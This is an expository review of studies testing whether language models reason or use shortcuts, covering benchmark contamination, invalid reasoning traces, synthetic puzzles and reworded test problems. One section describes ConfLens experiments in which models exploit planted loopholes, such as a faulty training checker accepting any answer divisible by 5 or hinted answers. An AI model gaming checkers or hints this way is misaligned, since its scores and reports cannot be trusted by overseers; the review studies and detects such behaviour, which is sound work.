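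One line of work uses questions that combine two facts. For example, a model can work out which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born by recalling the year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But it may have read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) removed questions whose subject and answer appeared together anywhere in about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded answers a model could guess from the rest of the question.

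One study tested 41 models on questions that require combining two facts, and counted only questions where the model knew each fact separately. When models had to answer directly, they succeeded about a third as often on questions filtered to remove shortcuts as on similar unfiltered ones. GPT-4o succeeded on 7.6% of questions when it answered directly and on 92.8% when it could write out the steps. When answering directly, it succeeded on 84.5% of questions where a country linked the two facts, but only 5.7% where a year did.

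Yang and colleagues examined the internals of only one model, Mistral 7B, for this comparison. They copied its internal state after it processed a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt and checked whether the model then produced "1984". The intermediate result appeared more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which fits the difference in accuracy. Pan and colleagues cite this work as showing that models don't form the intermediate result at all on questions with an available shortcut. The 2024 experiment supports a weaker claim, because it compared two kinds of filtered question.

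In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions. When the training problems always listed the steps in order, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, which were longer than any it had trained on. The researchers replaced parts of its internal state with values from a slightly different problem and observed how the answer changed. The effects moved through the network one step at a time, so this model computed the intermediate results.

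When the training problems listed the steps in varying order, the model learned to string the numbers together instead of working out each variable. In the chain a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, this gives the right value for c, since 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second step is b = 3 − a, the same calculation gives 9, but the right answer is −1. On five-step problems with the steps in order, accuracy was 92% when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 4% when two did.

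Larger models showed a similar pattern when they had to answer without writing anything down. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 30% when two steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems with no such step, so length can't explain the failures. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and infer that all four models use the same shortcut. But they examined only the models' answers, and subtracting a variable may just be harder without written steps.

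A model that writes out its reasoning may still use shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe a study of Llama 2 in which the model worked towards an answer directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two routes merged in later layers. They caution that much research on how models work internally uses toy models and artificial data, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to large models trained on ordinary text.

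### Leaked questions and practice on the same kind

Contamination can raise a score without any general shortcut, because a model that saw Cara's problem and its answer during training can recall "4". A model that practised on thousands of other comparisons may have learned to solve them. Both would answer Cara's problem correctly, but only the second would be likely to solve a new comparison.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call the second case "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They don't consider it malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. According to their institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, newer models seem to score higher on MMLU than older models that used the same amount of computation in initial training. Once the scores are adjusted for training on the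 test task, old and new models follow the same trend.

Evaluators can check for leaked questions by writing new ones of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the originals in difficulty. The match was close, as other annotators who had to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Models' accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower, with consistent drops in some model families and little or none in the leading models. Phi-2, a small model, dropped by 6%, so its original score was inflated, but it could clearly do some of the arithmetic because it still solved over half of the new problems.

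Another test checks whether a model can complete a question that should not have been in its training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. From that alone, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. On a benchmark released in 2025, it completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems word for word.

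This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the questions, but it doesn't show how many the model would have solved anyway. An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some idea of how much leaked items can raise a score. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every benchmark item. It averaged 61.2% after fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples.

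Reworded copies of test problems in training data make it hard to distinguish leakage from practice. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such copies in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would amount to learning to solve the test problem, even if the wording differed. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard filters mostly compare wording, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

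The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by just as much on the other half, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular items. Its score on a second benchmark, made up of detective stories, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. However, the model scored near chance on the detective stories throughout, so the flat result is weak evidence. Training on reworded MBPP tasks did raise accuracy on another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

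They also tried to reproduce a realistic amount of contamination by including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unduplicated half of MuSR than after clean training. The rate of four duplicates per item comes from MBPP, though, and Olmo's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. The duplicates also made up 5% of the training examples, which may be more than a developer would include from one benchmark by accident.

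### Patterned failures and random slips

If a model uses a shortcut, we can predict which problems it will get wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 word problems are comparisons like Cara's, and a model gets 20 of the 100 wrong. If the errors were random slips, we would expect about four of them to be on comparisons. If the model used the keyword rule and made no other mistakes, all 20 errors would be on comparisons.

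Such a pattern isn't proof of a shortcut, because slips are also more common on harder steps. Models in the study by Panda and colleagues did worse on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction, which doesn't require a shortcut to explain. The wrong answers themselves are more informative. A model following the keyword rule would answer 10 to Cara's problem, while a slip could produce 3, 5 or almost anything else. Claude Sonnet 4's errors on two-step DREM chains were similarly predictable, since every one matched the result of AND.

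A single right answer after faulty steps doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The test item may have leaked, or the model may have made a slip that didn't affect the result. A shortcut may also produce no mismatch between steps and answer, since a model can write valid steps that don't reflect how it reached the answer. To find such a case, an evaluator has to change the problem so that the shortcut gives a different answer, as tests with altered wording try to do, or look for signs of the shortcut while the model is working.

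### Detecting an answer chosen too early

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tried the second approach. It proposes that a model using a shortcut settles on its answer near the start of the trace and writes the rest to justify it, whereas a model that works the answer out should become confident more gradually.

Their method, ConfLens, cuts the trace after each step and makes the model begin its answer there. It then measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are for the next token:

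confidence = the sum of p × ln p over all possible next tokens

The value is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token, −0.69 if it splits it equally between two, and −1.39 if it splits it equally among four. ConfLens combines the values from all the cuts into one score, which is high if the model was confident from early on. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer.

To test the method, the researchers gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters tasks with loopholes. In one setting, the prompt gave the correct answer and attributed it to a Stanford professor. In another, the models trained on mathematics questions whose question number was the answer. In the third, a faulty checker used in training accepted any mathematical answer divisible by 5. The coding tasks had similar loopholes. In the first two settings, a response counted as a shortcut if the model answered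 correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. In the third, it counted if the answer passed the faulty checker but failed a proper one.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would give 0.5. ConfLens had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 on code. It classified responses more accurately than GPT-4o, which read the traces. A slower method that samples several answers at each cut did about as well on mathematics.

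The labels are imperfect, because a model that fails after the hint disappears may have made a random mistake on the second attempt. A model may also be confident early because it knows how to solve an easy problem, and Zhang and colleagues limited the mathematics test to difficult questions. They had planted all the shortcuts, and each pointed to an answer or a type of answer from the start. The keyword rule for word problems might be harder to detect in a long problem, since a model could misapply it at each step and become confident only near the end.

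## What happens to steps and answers on unfamiliar problems

A model that has learned a general method should keep getting steps and answers right when problems get longer or take a new form. To test this, researchers need to know what the model trained on and whether each step of its trace is right. Developers rarely publish the training data of commercial models, and those models write their traces in ordinary prose, which a program can't reliably check. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on synthetic problems. The program that generates each problem records every quantity and how it depends on the others, so a second program can check each step of a trace.

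### The iGSM problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created iGSM, a synthetic counterpart to the school arithmetic problems in GSM8k. Each problem states some quantities in random order and asks for another. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, use an example about a salt marsh, which in plainer English gives these facts:

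- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs the salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing each result by 23 and keeping the remainder. This keeps the numbers small, so the main difficulty is deciding what to calculate.

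| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | stated | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The last two quantities do not appear in the problem. The solver has to know that ilea and salivary glands are organs, and has to ignore the walruses. iGSM measures a solution's length in operations, and this one takes five.

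The checking program applies four tests to a trace. Every name in a step must be defined earlier, each step must use exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. A trace with 21 × 16 = 15 fails on arithmetic. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea, instead of the number of salivary glands, fails the second test even though the numbers of ilea and salivary glands are both 21. The program does not check which operation combines the quantities, so some wrong calculations pass.

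### Signs of learned reasoning

Ye and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. They counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were correct. Their model scored 99.1% at 15 operations and 76.8% at 23. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the training and test problems had no solution pattern in common, and 15-operation problems alone have at least 7 billion patterns, even ignoring names and numbers.

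The solutions also almost never included unneeded quantities. A model without a plan might calculate everything it could until it reached the answer, so Ye and colleagues infer that their model determines which quantities are needed before it starts to write.

Ye and colleagues looked for that plan inside the network with probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal state. Before the model wrote its first step, a probe identified which quantities the solution needed with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Probes on an untrained network did much worse. The internal state also contained dependencies between quantities irrelevant to the question, which no training solution had required. When a solution went wrong, about half the time the probe had misclassified the first faulty quantity as needed and ready to calculate. The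 probe's overall error rate was 1% to 2%. They conclude that the model had learned to reason and plan.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training with a model of 124 million parameters. They trained this "clean model" on problems of up to 15 operations, all with valid, minimal traces. They scored answers and traces separately, which the earlier study had not done. The clean model correctly answered 100.0% of a mixed set of problems of familiar lengths, but its answer accuracy fell to 83.3% at 20 operations and 58.0% at 23.

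| Out of 4,096 problems | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace passes, answer correct | 4,027 | 3,154 | 1,626 |
| Trace passes, answer wrong | 20 | 132 | 109 |
| Trace fails, answer correct | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Trace fails, answer wrong | 29 | 554 | 1,611 |
| Correct answers with a failed trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations only 42.4% of traces passed, almost 16 points below final-answer accuracy. At 15 operations 98.8% had passed. If accuracy per operation had stayed the same, the eight extra operations would have lowered that only to about 98%, so the model must have become less accurate at individual steps once problems were longer than those it had trained on.

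At 23 operations, 750 failed traces had correct answers, and 384 of these (51.2%) passed every syntactic and arithmetic check. A reader would have to compare those 384 with the problem to find the fault. Nearly always, a step used the wrong quantity.

These wrong quantities often left the answer unchanged. In 234 of the 750 traces, the faulty step still produced the right value, usually because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In one of these, it should have multiplied the number of mitral valves in a cheetah by the number of cells in each valve, but it used the number of cells in a different organ. The problem implied that the cheetah had no mitral valves, so the product was zero either way. In another trace, the model calculated a total as 15 instead of 6, but the error cancelled out because the answer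 depended only on the difference between that total and a number 5 greater than it.

The 31.6% figure therefore depends partly on how iGSM works. About 15% of its answers are 0, so an error is more likely to have no effect on the answer than in most arithmetic. Some of the 234 same-value steps may also be sound, since a solver can swap two quantities that the problem states are equal, as in the manatee example. If all of them were sound, the figure would fall to about 22%. Another 352 traces didn't parse, and some of these contain only a notation slip, such as a capital U for a quantity the model had named with a small u.

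The program is too lenient in other cases. Among the traces that passed despite wrong answers, all 20 at 15 operations and 124 of the 132 at 20 operations used the right quantities but paired them wrongly. One multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. A stricter checker would have rejected these traces, so they are not cases of correct steps with a wrong answer.

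The new model was also weaker than the original. It gave a correct answer with a passing trace on 39.7% of 23-operation problems, compared with the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues reported, and doubling its training raised this only to 41.3%. The share of correct answers with invalid traces also differed between the models. It was about 32% for the new model but at most 23.2% for the original, even if the original answered every remaining problem correctly. A second run of the new model's recipe scored only 47.3% on answers at 23 operations, but the share of its correct answers with invalid traces was again about 32%.

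### Traces swapped between problems

To find out how much the content of traces matters, Puduppully and colleagues trained another model with mismatched traces. They followed each training problem with a trace from a different problem, then the correct answer to the original problem. The model never wrote a valid trace. Given a problem about how many bones a shark has, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, then correctly answered 11.

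This model still answered 81.7% of problems of familiar lengths correctly. On longer problems it scored between 16% and 18%, barely above the about 15% it would get by always answering 0.

The model was already failing on the longer problems within its training range, not only on problems beyond it. The average of 81.7% obscures this because it is weighted towards short problems, which the generator favours. Problems of one to four operations make up 48% of the mixed test, and those of ten or more make up 16%.

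| Operations | Clean traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 89.2% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 100.0% | 56.7% | 72.9% |
| 12 | 100.0% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |

The swapped-trace model would average 63% if all 15 problem lengths counted equally, but it averaged only about 30% on mixed-test problems with ten or more operations. A single score on a benchmark of mostly short problems would show little of this weakness on longer ones.

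The last column gives results for a model trained to answer without a trace. It averaged 87.6% on the mixed test, so the irrelevant traces didn't help. The high score of the swapped-trace model shows that a small network can solve short problems without useful written steps. Relevant steps helped greatly on longer problems, and at 15 operations the clean model scored four times as high as the no-trace model.

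### Traces with scrambled openings

In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the words and symbols in the first 10% of each training trace's sentences. Because they shuffled whole sentences, this scrambled about 21% of the text. The model learned to begin its own traces with a scrambled block, so none of them passed the checks. Its accuracy was still almost the same as the clean model's, at 98.5% on problems with 15 operations and 60.1% on those with 23. With 30% of sentences shuffled, accuracy fell to 74.9% at 15 operations and 43.5% at 20, but stayed far above the no-trace model's.

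So a trace can help a model without being readable, but these shuffled traces, unlike the swapped ones, still contain much of the solution. In one trace from the model trained with 30% shuffling, the scrambled block included the values 13 and 22, and later steps used both correctly. The readable part reached the right answer without an arithmetic error. "No valid trace" therefore covers very different cases, including a solution with a garbled opening and steps that belong to another problem, such as canned broth in a problem about sharks.

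### Unneeded steps and changed questions

Minimal solutions are weaker evidence of planning if the model is just copying the style of its training traces. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40.2% of the traces it generated were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the clean model.

The training examples determine whether a model leaves out unneeded steps. But the clean model may still have been planning, because imitating minimal solutions on a new problem requires working out which steps are unneeded. The model that calculated everything was more accurate on the longest problems, scoring 68.7% at 23 operations against 58.0% for the clean model. Its training traces contained more steps, which may have prepared it better for long solutions.

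Changing the question gives a better test. In training, the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain, which no other quantity depends on. A model could therefore write minimal solutions by working towards the end of the chain without using the question. If the salt marsh question asked for salivary glands instead, the two organ totals would become unnecessary, and a model that works this way might calculate them anyway.

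The clean model sometimes did this. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems that had unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% when the question changed. In a version with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities the model computed were on the chain to the original question, although that chain contained only 18% to 28% of the unneeded quantities available.

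Puduppully and colleagues correctly conclude that the standard test can't distinguish minimality from planning. Their claim that minimality fails under changed questions is too strong, since over 90% of the correctly answered problems still had no unneeded steps. The model seems to have used the actual question most of the time, with some bias towards the one it predicted. Ye and colleagues had already noticed extra steps after changing the question. Their probes had usually marked the extra quantities as needed, so they attributed the steps to planning errors, which is compatible with such a bias.

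The new study did not measure internal states, so it does not affect the evidence from the probes. An invalid trace doesn't rule out sound computation inside the network. Both studies also used small models and formulaic sentences, so neither shows how often large commercial models write invalid traces on unfamiliar problems.

### Letter puzzles with new combinations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach a more negative conclusion from simpler problems. They use a system called DataAlchemy to train models to transform short strings of letters. The instruction F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instructions F1 and then F2, the model should write NCCY in its trace and CCYN as its answer.

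The models scored 100% on combinations they had trained on and 0.01% on a new combination of familiar instructions. They scored 0% on the most unfamiliar test, but this result is less informative because the test used an instruction that had never appeared in training, so no solver could know what it meant.

Both kinds of mismatch appeared. After training on every pair of instructions except F2 followed by F2, the model wrote a correct trace on all the new problems but a correct answer on only 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as correct reasoning with wrong answers. But the trace contains only the result of the first instruction, and the model carries out the second as it writes the answer. A wrong answer therefore means the model got the second step wrong, so this is not a reasoning-output dissociation.

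A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 showed the opposite mismatch when it had to do F2 first. It got every answer right with a wrong trace, apparently because it still applied F1 first. The order doesn't change the result of these two instructions. For example, APPL becomes CCYN either way. When the researchers paired F2 with an instruction that reverses the letters, where order does matter, the scores for answers and traces were both 0%.

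Larger models had the same difficulty. After fine-tuning on the puzzles, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 100% on familiar combinations but 8.5% and 0.01%, respectively, on new ones. Zhao and colleagues call written reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

That conclusion seems too broad to draw from this training. The models saw at most a few combinations, so they had little need to learn each instruction as a separate operation. The iGSM models trained on an enormous variety of problems and solved many that were longer than any in training. That variety probably explains much of the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

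Zhao and colleagues also gave an example from a commercial model, which the current version of their paper omits. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, they asked Google's Gemini whether the United States was founded in a leap year. Gemini reasoned that 1776 was a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and is not a century year, and then concluded that it was a normal year. The answer clearly contradicts the reasoning, but the leap-year rule is common knowledge, so the example is weak evidence of what happens on unfamiliar problems. When The Decoder tried the question, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed no reasoning trace, got it wrong.

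### Search traces in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces were logs of A*, a search algorithm that at each step explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. A program can replay a model's log and detect any illegal move, such as exploring a wall.

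As with iGSM, correct answers became weaker evidence of valid traces on longer problems. On searches of familiar length, 67.8% of the model's paths were correct, and 87.9% of those had valid traces. On the longest searches, 16.2% of paths were correct, and 51.8% of those had valid traces.

In the main experiment, a model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, compared with 83.3% for a model trained with swapped traces and 10.0% for one trained on solutions alone. On unfamiliar cave-like mazes, the swapped-trace model solved 11.7% and the correct-trace model solved none. In a second pair of models, trained on a different kind of maze, the swapped-trace model solved 95.4% of the cave-like mazes and the correct-trace model solved 62.1%.

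Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of traces matters more than their meaning. Accuracy fell when they swapped some of the training traces, but recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. *Position* (2025), a companion paper, also proposes that a consistent pattern in the training data may be what helps.

Further training with rewards for correct paths raised the second correct-trace model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the share of its correct paths with valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%. The first model's traces did not get worse, so the decline isn't inevitable.

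Puduppully and colleagues suggest why swapped traces worked on unfamiliar mazes but not on longer iGSM problems. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, while longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence. A network can do only a limited number of these calculations internally, so on long enough problems it has to write down useful intermediate results.

This explanation fits the gradual collapse of the swapped-trace model in iGSM. It doesn't explain why irrelevant traces were so much better than none in the mazes but slightly worse than none in iGSM. Valmeekam and colleagues report results on longer searches only for a model trained on correct traces. Repeating that test with swapped traces would show whether they also stop working when a maze needs a longer search.

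## Tests that separate meaning from familiar wording

Researchers can't choose what a commercial model trains on, but they can write problems on which following the meaning and relying on familiar wording lead to different answers. They can reword a problem without changing what it asks. A model that follows the meaning should keep its score, while one that relies on familiar wording may not. They can also change the problem but keep the wording almost the same. A model that relies on familiar wording should then give the answer to the original problem.

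A test can give a logic operator a new name or give its usual name a new meaning. The Novel Operator Test renames XOR as ZENT but keeps its truth table. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) use 30 logic and circuit problems that keep the usual names of operators and gates but redefine what they do. When a model reverts to the usual definition anyway, they call it semantic override.

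### An example of each design

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a short family problem that is easy to reword: "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. The problem could be reworded without changing the answer: "Bob's sister Alice has six sisters and three brothers. How many sisters does Bob have?" A model that reliably solves one version and reliably fails the other is using something besides the meaning.

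*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite design, starting from well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

They can't. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons ended up one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, so their difference would be 0. Those two counts would therefore have to start a multiple of 3 apart, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

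Malek and colleagues then change 13 to 15. The purple and yellow chameleons can now pair off, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. The text is almost identical, but the puzzle has become easy and its answer has changed from no to yes, so a model that recites the famous solution will get it wrong.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues published an influential early test of this sort, GSM-Symbolic, in 2024. They turned school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates, filled them with new values, and added irrelevant information to some problems. According to a summary by Malek and colleagues, both changes lowered the scores of common models.

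Nezhurina and colleagues object that the results are not conclusive evidence that strong models break down. They argue that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the altered problems well.

New numbers can also make a problem harder. Replacing 6 × 7 with 68 × 73 keeps the structure but adds several steps where the model can make an arithmetic error, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model had memorised the original. Small drops can also be due to chance. If a model with 90% accuracy is tested on 100 problems, its score has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

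Adding irrelevant information to a problem also tests whether a solver can tell which details matter. If a model subtracts a number it should have ignored, that shows it is easily distracted, not that it was repeating a familiar solution. A cleaner test would keep the arithmetic trivial and add nothing to the text.

### The Alice problems

Nezhurina and colleagues built such a test from the family problem. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, each brother has M + 1 sisters, whatever N is. They used four pairs of numbers, none above 7, so the arithmetic was equally easy each time. Each model answered every version at least 30 times with each style of prompt.

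GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. With 60 attempts per version, the standard error is at most 6.5 points, so chance can't explain a difference that large. Its average over all four was 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never gave a right answer. (In some of the weaker models' few correct responses, several mistakes happened to produce the right number. The researchers read these responses and marked them wrong.)

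To test whether the models lacked a basic skill, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had failed the original did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The last control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and also requires counting Alice as a girl. Unlike that control, the original requires the model to consider the family from the brother's side.

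That extra step could explain a low score, but not GPT-4's pattern, because a model that couldn't take the brother's point of view should fail with every pair of numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise the same structure in each version. The results support this, though they don't show why particular numbers helped or hurt.

Reasoning models did better on average. The researchers tested them on three related problems, because the original had been public since May 2024 and might have leaked into training data. Two are harder than the original, and the third, AIW Friends, is about as hard but replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends.

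| Model | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

A high score on competition mathematics did not guarantee a high score on the friends problem. DeepSeek-R1's results also varied widely between versions that differed only in their numbers. The distilled Qwen model, which scored 0.3%, failed differently. It was wrong on nearly every attempt at every version, so it probably misread the problem in the same way each time, and its answers hardly depended on the numbers.

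OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged above 70% across the three related problems, although contamination could have helped them. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. The answer to each main version has the form M + 1, so a model could fail these problems and still be robust on most others.

### Puzzles made easy

Malek and colleagues used small edits to make 97 well-known puzzles easy, as they did with the chameleon puzzle. People graded the models' final answers. All ten models in this comparison did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%.

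The models might have been bad at the easy problems for some other reason. To check, the researchers rewrote 64 of them with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. The chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
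|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this second comparison did better when the easy problem no longer resembled the famous one, with gains of 5 to 19 points. o3's 5-point gain is only about three problems out of 64 and means little alone, but gains in all nine models are hard to attribute to chance.

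Familiar wording explains only part of the difficulty, though. GPT-4o lost 25 points on the easy versions and recovered 19 in the new setting, while o1 lost 27 and recovered only 9. Even in the new setting, o1 did worse on the easy problems than on the original puzzles, so something else made them hard for it. The figures also conflict with those for the full set. GPT-4o's 33% on 64 easy versions is 21 right answers, but its 19.6% on all 97 is only 19, so the two tables must come from different runs or different grading.

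The written solutions are more direct evidence of recall. In 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the easy versions, annotators found assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. In 22 of them, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original's.

o1's answer to the easy chameleon puzzle was correct but its argument wasn't. It adapted the famous proof, found that the usual contradiction no longer arose, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. But the absence of that contradiction shows only that one obstacle has gone. The response never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. An accuracy score counts this as a success.

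Some of the copied solutions didn't acknowledge that the puzzle differed from the famous original. A possible defence of the models is that the change looks like a misprint, and a person who knew the original might also assume that 15 should have been 13. That would be a reasonable guess, but a good response would mention it.

### Sums disguised as sentences

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models simple additions in a made-up notation. The prompt lists a symbol for each digit, for plus and for equals, and gives a calculation in those symbols. In the most misleading prompts, the symbols are words that together form a question. In one case, "France" stands for plus and each of the other words stands for a digit, so "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" means 34825 + 6071. The right response is 40896 rather than Paris.

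The researchers used the same five additions with increasingly misleading symbols and ran each prompt ten times, so every percentage below is based on 50 responses.

| What the symbols look like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
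| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The sums are identical in every row, so harder arithmetic can't explain why GPT-4o's score fell from 94% to 40%. GPT-4o never answered the disguised question, and all its errors were wrong sums, which suggests that the familiar sentence interfered with looking up the digits or adding them. DeepSeek-R1 answered the disguised question 10% of the time and failed to settle on an answer in another 16%, but wrong sums were its most common failure too.

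The experiment is small. The 50 responses in each cell come from only five sentences, so one awkward sentence can lower a score by 20 points. Some of the sentences also use commas or question marks as digits, which may cause errors regardless of meaning. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have the same scores in four of the five rows. De Leeuw and colleagues don't explain this, and it could be a mistake in the table.

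Their conclusion that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning is hard to accept, because in their own results o1 was right in at least 94% of cases at every level. Even GPT-4o scored 94% on meaningless letters, so it could usually apply a notation it had just been given. The results support a narrower conclusion, that familiar sentences disrupted this ability in two of the four models and did much less harm in the others.

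### Invented languages

A series of failures can't show that models never follow meaning, because a single clear success would refute that. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues looked for such successes in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). "Stochastic parrot" is a common name for the idea that a language model only recombines patterns in its training text. The strong version they tested holds that these patterns are superficial, such as which words tend to occur together.

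The models received descriptions of invented languages, with no examples of correct output. The languages' rules conflict with ordinary text, so a model that wrote whatever usually comes next would break them. The five settings tested were GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode, OLMo 2, and a Llama 3 base model, which has had no training to follow instructions. Each produced 50 outputs per rule.

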